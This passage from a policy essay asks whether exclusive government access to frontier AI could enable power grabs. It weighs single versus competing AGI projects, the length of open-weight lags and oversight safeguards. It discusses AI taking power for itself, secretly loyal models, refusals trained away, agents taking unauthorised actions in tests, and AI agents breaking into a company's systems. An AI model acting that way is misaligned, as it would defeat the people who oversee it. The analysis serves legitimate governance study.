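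The rules protect committee members from one another better than they protect outsiders. During the 2028 election, the committee includes the president and several allies but few supporters of the opposition candidate. It still gives both major parties equal access to the AI, partly on principle and partly because its members fear whistleblowers and the reaction of Congress, the courts and the public. The opposition candidate says Congress should control the AI. The vice president, who is running to succeed the president, replies that Congress would be too slow, and wins easily.

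The opposition candidate can get the same advice as the administration, but the administration still has the advantages of office. By then it has signed a popular peace treaty with China that its AI negotiated, and has released a public model with instructions to improve people's opinion of AI.

In the summary of *AI 2027*, the AI obeys senior company and government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity". Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not recommend this outcome. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team has since published its preferred future, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In that scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and use the time to spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. *AI 2027* refers readers to Forethought for more analysis of power grabs, so it illustrates Forethought's argument but isn't independent evidence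 for it.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most kinds of thinking. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power.

Competitors have the technical skill to notice wrongdoing at a rival and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, which gives the rest of society better tools. A president has limited time, so several projects would probably stay more independent of the White House than a single project would. Designers could write checks and balances into a single project, but its leaders might ignore them once they had enough power, while competing companies can't remove their rivals so easily.

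The researchers say they would change their minds if they found that a single project was the only way to protect models from theft, or that regulation would fail to stop companies from racing each other recklessly. They also say the answer depends on the risk that AI escapes human control, which they rate lower than many people in the field do.

They suggest some designs between the extremes. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with private companies to adapt and sell. Without a central project, the government could make the leading developer sell its rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Either rule would limit how far ahead one group could get, but it wouldn't help much if officials could suspend it for national security reasons, the grounds on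 which they restricted Fable 5 in June 2026.

An international project could add foreign governments as a check on a leader's power, a possibility that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores. Foreign partners might object if an American president misused the model against them, but they'd have less reason to defend an American opposition party.

### Would anyone's lead last long enough?

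Events in 2026 are evidence against lasting exclusive access, because companies had the strongest known models at the same time as the agencies, and other organisations usually caught up within weeks or months. AI Futures Project has also changed its assumptions about how far ahead the leading company would be. Its *AI 2027* put the fictional company OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), several companies compete for the lead and two of them are only a month behind.

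A short lead could still matter if AI began to speed up its own development. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a multiplier. If AI makes research 50 percent faster, a month's lead equals a month and a half of ordinary progress in methods. The scenario's most dangerous model multiplies the pace by 70, so the same month equals 70 months, or almost six years. The forecasters warn that diminishing returns would eventually slow such gains, and computing power would not grow at the same rate. People who agree that leads are short today can still disagree about the danger, because some think sudden acceleration could make a gap of weeks decisive, while others expect steady progress and think rivals would catch up first.

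### Can AI replace officials yet?

Current AI systems are too unreliable to run a state without people. Agents sometimes took unauthorised actions in the British tests, and Anthropic's chief executive thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. A leader who handed an illegal operation to such systems would risk mistakes that exposed it.

A comment under *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI, because human supervisors might refuse to take part. That would make it easy for an AI with its own goals to take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one could go ahead and cause a worse outcome than an ordinary coup.

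The people who supply physical force are the hardest for AI to replace. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, and no AI army could replace them. *AI 2027* imagines converting a tenth of American car factories to make 100,000 robots a month, but only after AI has surpassed human experts at almost everything.

Surveillance offices are a more plausible place to start. Project Minaret needed analysts to read what its watch lists collected, and a language model could now let far fewer people monitor far more messages. This wouldn't let a president rule alone, but it would reduce the number of employees who know about an operation and might object, file a complaint or talk to a reporter. An administration could therefore use AI to weaken one of the main ways the public learns about abuses long before it could replace a whole agency.

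People in secret programmes often go along with abuses. Polish officers broke into Krzysztof Brejza's phone during two campaigns, and employees of the state broadcaster put altered versions of his messages on air. Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, so obedient machines shouldn't be compared with an ideal civil service.

### Soldiers, states, courts and company staff

Even a leader with the best AI would face institutions that could correct abuses of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises this objection to claims that move too quickly from concentrated power to catastrophe. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain how influence would become harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

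Even if an AI system can do the work a leader assigns, he can't put it in an office that someone else has the power to fill. Trump could not have replaced Raffensperger with software, because Georgia's voters had elected him. States and counties run American elections, and the president appoints none of their election officials. Governors also command their states' National Guard units unless the president lawfully takes those units into federal service. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy Guard troops in Illinois while a lawsuit over the deployment continued.

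Judges depend on other people more than governors do. They have no army, and the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department. Judge Lin's ruling restored Anthropic's access to government customers because agency staff obeyed it. If software controlled an agency's contracts and payments, officials could order the software to ignore a judgment without needing any clerk to agree. A judge could still hold those officials in contempt, but would have to rely on the executive branch to punish them.

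The resignations threatened in 2004 over Bush's surveillance programme show how AI could weaken resistance inside the government. James Comey, the acting attorney general, could refuse because the White House wanted his signature. He knew what was wrong with the programme because lawyers below him had examined it and told him. If a model controlled by the White House had replaced those lawyers, Comey would still have been in office but would have known much less about the programme's problems.

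Company employees have power too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Aschenbrenner thinks the episode shows that AI companies' special governance structures don't work. It also shows that employees can use their power to protect a leader from the people meant to supervise him. That power shrinks as AI does more of their work. If the government runs the model on its own computers, employees also can't object to uses they don't know about.

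These institutions make a sudden seizure of power in the United States very unlikely with the AI of 2026. They offer less protection against incumbents who entrench themselves gradually, through steps that each look lawful or stay secret. The Forethought argument would become much stronger if automated forces grew large enough to defeat human ones, because governors and judges rely on people willing to enforce the law.

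### Would company custody be safer?

A company could misuse exclusive access as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the possibility of a leading AI company quickly building an automated military from scratch. Voters couldn't dismiss the company's executives, who would also get each new model before the government did.

A developer could keep its lead through business methods that don't resemble a coup. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant wrote that established companies can use their control of computing power, exclusive supply deals and patent lawsuits to squeeze new ones. Other comments concerned the share of the stock market held by a few AI companies and the disadvantage of poorer countries. These experts saw concentration as an economic problem as well as a political one.

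But a company starts without most of the powers that a president already has. It can't classify evidence, order an arrest or command troops, and a court or regulator can inspect its computers. It would have to use AI to build those powers or to capture officials who have them, so a government needs a much smaller AI advantage to do serious harm at home.

The most dangerous arrangement would be a single company supplying the government, with no rival able to say what its model can do. Having several independent developers makes this harder, but doesn't prevent it if they all want the same contracts, as the Defense Department's deals with Anthropic's competitors showed.

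### Protections and their weak points

Sharing the same model with several branches of government would reduce the gap. Congress, the courts and both parties could use it to find flaws in their own systems before an agency used it against them, and to check claims about what it can do. But equal access has to include comparable computing power and the version the agency uses. The executive branch also must not control who has access, or it could cut off a rival when the rival most needed the model.

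Logs of how a model is used help with abuses that shared access can't prevent. Outside inspectors could see who gave the model an instruction, when and for what purpose, and could use their own AI to search millions of records. But the agency would control those records, and if it possesses the model, it could run a copy that doesn't keep logs. Inspectors would therefore also need to account for the computers the agency uses. The CIA's search of Senate files shows why inspectors should keep their own copies of the logs on their own machines.

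The inspectors also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 inspectors general. He also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had investigated the NSA's collection of telephone records, leaving it without enough members to act officially. An inspector chosen by both parties in Congress would be harder to intimidate, though the courts might not let that inspector control how an agency carries out the law.

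In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose designing AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people they work for tell them not to. The proposal is meant to restore the possibility of refusal by preventing "AI henchmen", agents that break the law out of obedience to their users. An NSA agent designed this way would refuse to break into an opposition party's email, as a conscientious analyst would.

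This protection depends on the agent understanding the law and the facts correctly. John Yoo's secret opinions declared warrantless surveillance lawful, and a system instructed to follow the Justice Department's interpretation would have accepted them. Officials could also invent a court order or divide an illegal job into harmless-looking tasks. In a harder case from *AI 2027*, a chief executive whose AI must follow company orders could tell it to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive, which would probably not be illegal. *AI 2027* suggests forbidding secret changes to future systems' goals and having military AI leave genuine constitutional crises to human forces.

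A system that refuses too readily is also dangerous because it might block a lawful military operation after misreading an ambiguous statute. Elected officials could fairly object to a company's model overruling them. Having the system refuse strictly in clear cases and leave doubtful ones to a human judge would reduce this problem. But whoever has the model's weights can train the refusals away, and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling lets the Defense Department treat a supplier's built-in refusals as a security risk.

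The remaining proposal is to prevent a single chain of command over government AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command to ensure that no person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. The comparison is poor because an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's approval. Two-person rules stop crew members from launching on their own, but they don't limit the president.

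A better rule would require several independent officials to approve any change to the instructions that govern an agency's AI, as the full committee must in *AI 2027*. Some of those officials would need to be people the president can't dismiss at will, and a president would probably challenge that in court as an intrusion on executive power. Buying from several companies is easier, and the Defense Department already does it. This stops one developer's hidden loyalties from spreading to every system, but the same commander in chief still controls all of the systems.

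## Whether frontier AI differs in kind from earlier classified technologies

The argument that AI could enable seizures of power depends on the claim that AI removes a limit every earlier government faced, the need for people willing to carry out its orders. If that claim is right, frontier AI differs in kind from earlier classified technologies, because existing safeguards rely on that need. If AI only makes familiar abuses cheaper and faster, it differs in degree, and Congress could adapt the rules it wrote for nuclear weapons and wiretaps.

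### Five technologies, six criteria

The entries for frontier AI describe the models and arrangements of 2026.

| Criterion | Nuclear weapons | Codebreaking | Bulk surveillance | Commercial spyware | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable at home against rivals | Hardly | Yes, if rivals encrypt | Yes | Yes, phone by phone | Yes, in several ways |
| People needed | About 130,000 at the wartime peak | About 9,000 at Bletchley Park | Analysts, plus cooperative telephone companies | A small team of operators | Thousands to build, few to use |
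| Ease of detection | High, because tests scatter fallout | Very low | Low without a leak | Moderate, because it leaves traces on phones | Low if the agency holds the model |
| Speed of spread | Four years to a second country | Years or decades | Years | As fast as governments can buy it | Weeks to rival companies, months to everyone |
| Civilian equivalent | Power stations, but no bombs | Published cryptography since the 1970s | Telephone bills and advertising data | No lawful one | Nearly the same model, on public sale |
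| Can outsiders judge it? | Partly | Rarely | Only with the files | Yes, by examining phones | Yes for public versions, rarely for others |

Of the earlier classified technologies, nuclear weapons are the worst guide to frontier AI on almost every point of comparison. A bomb was nearly useless against a rival political party, and nobody could hide a test. American aircraft detected fallout from the first Soviet test within days.

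Codebreaking is a better guide to secrecy. The public learned only in the 1970s what staff had done at Bletchley Park, the British centre that read German ciphers in the Second World War. A lead in codebreaking could also last a long time. In 1974 IBM's designers of a cipher for American banks and agencies knew of a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it but kept the method secret after talking to the NSA. Two Israeli academics published it about 16 years later. Until then, hardly anyone outside could have asked how far ahead the NSA was, because they did not know about the method.

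Frontier AI can be used domestically, like spyware, and is hard to observe, like codebreaking. A small staff can operate it. But it is the only one of the five technologies that has a nearly identical product on public sale. A party's technicians could never buy a slightly weaker or older version of the atomic bomb or differential cryptanalysis.

### The case for a difference in kind

Earlier tools each did one job. Pegasus could copy Krzysztof Brejza's messages, but people had to choose which ones to use, alter them and put them on television. A single frontier model could find the flaw in a mail server, search the stolen archive for embarrassing passages and draft a speech using them. American law deals with hacking, surveillance and propaganda separately, and different committees oversee them. The NSA's benchmark is similarly narrow, testing only for hacking.

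AI models are also much easier to copy. A second bomb needed as much plutonium as the first, but a copied model needs only another computer to run on. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack against a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000, which is too little for any agency to hire a thousand skilled hackers.

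AI could also do the work of staff who might refuse or leak, which is central to Forethought's argument. The history of codebreaking suggests that such staff may provide only limited protection. Thousands of people at Bletchley Park kept their secret for almost thirty years because they believed in the work. A large staff is a safeguard mainly when many of its members think their work is wrong, and officials can keep most of them from knowing enough to judge.

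The last claim is that AI may speed its own improvement, which could turn a small lead into a large one. A stockpile of bombs did not help physicists design a better bomb, and none of the other four technologies could speed its own improvement to the same extent. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but no single owner has gained a permanent advantage.

### The case for a difference in degree

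Exclusive knowledge was a problem before frontier AI. Bush's lawyers, the Atomic Energy Commission and the NSA's cryptographers all knew things their overseers could not check, and this imbalance did not depend on the technology being intelligent. The December 2026 notice about weak cryptography, in which agencies withheld the names of affected systems, closely resembles the IBM case.

Secret agencies have had general-purpose technology before. Bletchley Park had Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, by early 1944, and Britain kept it secret for three decades. The secrecy gave the British government no lasting monopoly on computing, because engineers elsewhere were solving the same problems, and by 1951 companies were selling computers.

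The largest difference from the atomic programme is that private firms build frontier models. The government owned the bomb, the factories and the uranium, but in 2026 it was a customer and tester of other people's models, and it got most of them at the same time as Cisco or Microsoft. Companies that sell to the public also want their products to be widely used.

Others then copy or match the product. The most important copies are open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers cannot withdraw these models or monitor their use once people have them, and that users can remove the safeguards. This is a serious and permanent risk to public safety, but it has an advantage for the balance between a government and its rivals, because no official can cut off a party that already has a copy.

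Outsiders have already used such a model to defend themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week. A national party's headquarters would probably be slow to adapt too.

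### How long a lead lasts

Leads between the top American companies are short. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was the first model to finish the 32 steps of the simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on April 23, also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. By those public dates, Anthropic's lead on this test was 16 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has noted that sceptics argue GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several other hacking tests and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe.

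Sixteen days understates how long a party's technicians had to wait, because the public GPT-5.5 had safeguards against hacking. They could get a model without effective refusals only from open-weight developers, who were further behind, though researchers disagree about how far.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it won at least 5 percent of comparisons that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The true lag may be longer still, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private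 tests and companies do not always release their best models.

AISI measured only hacking and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from February 2026 on short tasks and a model from November 2025 on simulated attacks. CAISI, the American testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. On October 16, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months and ranked GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

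The newest estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier differ. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the lag of Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, could grow to nine months. The United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American developers were making it harder to distill their models, which means training another model on their outputs. Several leading Chinese companies deny having relied on distillation. But on December 3 the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the frontier and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures cover different abilities and tests, so they don't establish a trend. They all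 fit a range of three to nine months, and the best-supported range for hacking is four to seven months.

A model can also catch up on one test without catching up in practice. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that an earlier Moonshot model finished the simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. But on average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the best American models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

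Officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing, yet it published that assessment with its British counterpart on July 23. The halt therefore left some room for reports on Chinese models, and those reports gave outsiders an idea of what the best American models could do.

### What a lead is worth

Researchers often describe a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes at a chosen rate of success. AISI uses 80 percent. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed four times out of five on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If horizons double at a steady rate, the length of task that the leader's model can handle, compared with everyone else's, is:

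relative advantage = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

A lead of one doubling time gives a twofold advantage, and a lead of two doubling times gives a fourfold advantage. The doubling time is uncertain. In November 2025, AISI estimated it at eight months for hacking tasks. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Data on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that also measures time horizons, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

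| Lead time | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 9 months | 2.2 | 4.8 | 22.6 |

If the public's best model can reliably do tasks that take an expert ten hours, and that length doubles every four months, an agency with the full 30 days of pre-release access could do tasks of about 12 hours, and one with a six-month lead could do tasks of about 28 hours. Neither would have an advantage on a five-hour task, because the public model can do it too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes the same point about open and closed models for tasks under eight hours. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimated that open models lag by 4.4 months and that closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long. The formula gives the same ratio with Mozilla's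 5.5-month doubling time for closed models.

The lead time to use in the formula depends on the task. For drafting speeches or analysing a tax plan, the opposition can use the closed model as soon as the company sells it, so the government's lead is the review period and its advantage is at most about 1.2. The public version's safeguards block help with breaking into a computer, so the opposition's technicians must use an open-weight model that is four to seven months behind. That gives an agency that has a version without safeguards an advantage of 2 to 3.4. If the agency also had the closed model 30 days before release, the range would be about 2.4 to 4.

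This makes access without safeguards more valuable to a misbehaving government than 30 days of early access, though most of the public argument in 2026 was about early access. Giving the opposition's technicians vetted access would remove most of the difference.

### Ceilings, refusals and computing power

The formula is less precise than it looks for the newest models, because researchers can no longer measure them properly. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and it completed the sixth too when researchers lifted their limit on how much text it could process. These tasks are therefore too easy to show how far apart the two models are. Both models also far exceeded AISI's earlier trends, and the institute doesn't know whether this was a single jump or the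 start of a faster trend.

Measuring a model's advantage in hours also hides capability thresholds. If only one of two models can take control of a browser, only its user can read the target's email, whatever the ratio of the models' time horizons. Kimi K3's failure in all 41 cases suggests that the gap in July was wider in practice than a factor of 2 or 3.

Computing power can widen or narrow a lead. AISI found that models got further in the simulated attack when they could process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. Agencies with large budgets can therefore get more out of the same model. But a poorer user can make up for a weaker model by trying repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, a model that succeeds 1 time in 10 would need 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A later version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded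 6 times in 10, would need three. These success rates come from only ten attempts each. A real target might also notice the failed attempts, whereas AISI's simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The later version of Mythos Preview raised the success rate from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 without a new public release, so release dates are an unreliable guide to who is ahead. An agency that received each improved version immediately could increase its lead even if the public never heard of a new model.

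The disadvantage would also vary among the people shut out. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but it could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. Many congressional campaigns probably have small, weakly defended networks too, so even attackers without exclusive access could endanger them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Anyone with that model and a modest budget could use the same method against a campaign whose staff used Firefox.

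### What would change the verdict

Evidence from 2026 suggests that exclusive access to frontier AI differs in degree from exclusive access to earlier secret technologies. It gives a much shorter lead than the NSA had in cryptography or the United States had during its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb. Frontier AI comes closer to differing in kind in its domestic uses, because a few people with one system could do work that once needed several agencies. The short lead currently limits the damage those uses can do, but only as long as companies keep releasing their models and rivals keep catching up.

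A legal bar on release could remove the difference between frontier AI and earlier classified technologies. Congress has a precedent in the rule that made atomic data secret from the moment it existed, and a similar rule for model weights would prevent developers from selling their models. The frontier AI bills circulating in December would give the government a narrower power to block dangerous models, which could have the same effect on a particular model. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

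Such a law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept publishing their weights, people outside the government would still get comparable models after a delay. But the delay would probably grow, because companies can't distil a model that nobody sells. If Congress also barred Americans from running foreign models, an opposition party would have no lawful substitute. The history of encryption suggests such a ban would be hard to sustain. For decades the government restricted exports of strong ciphers, but foreign programmers wrote their own, and in 2000 it lifted most of the limits. Frontier models take far more money and scarcer chips to build than encryption software, so a ban on them might last longer.

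AI research that accelerates itself would change this conclusion even without a new law. If horizons doubled every month, a 30-day lead would mean horizons twice as long, and a six-month lead would mean horizons 64 times as long. Open-weight developers could offset this only by speeding up as well. The near-simultaneous release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggests that, so far, leading companies are advancing by similar methods and at a similar pace. If the gap between the two best companies on the same tests grew over several models, that would be evidence that one had pulled ahead.

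The gap could also open through commercial decisions. A developer whose best model greatly speeds up its own research might earn more by keeping the model than by selling it. An agency with access to the developer's internal systems could then be many months ahead of the public. The published estimates of the lag would not include this lead because they compare released models, so they could remain at four months.
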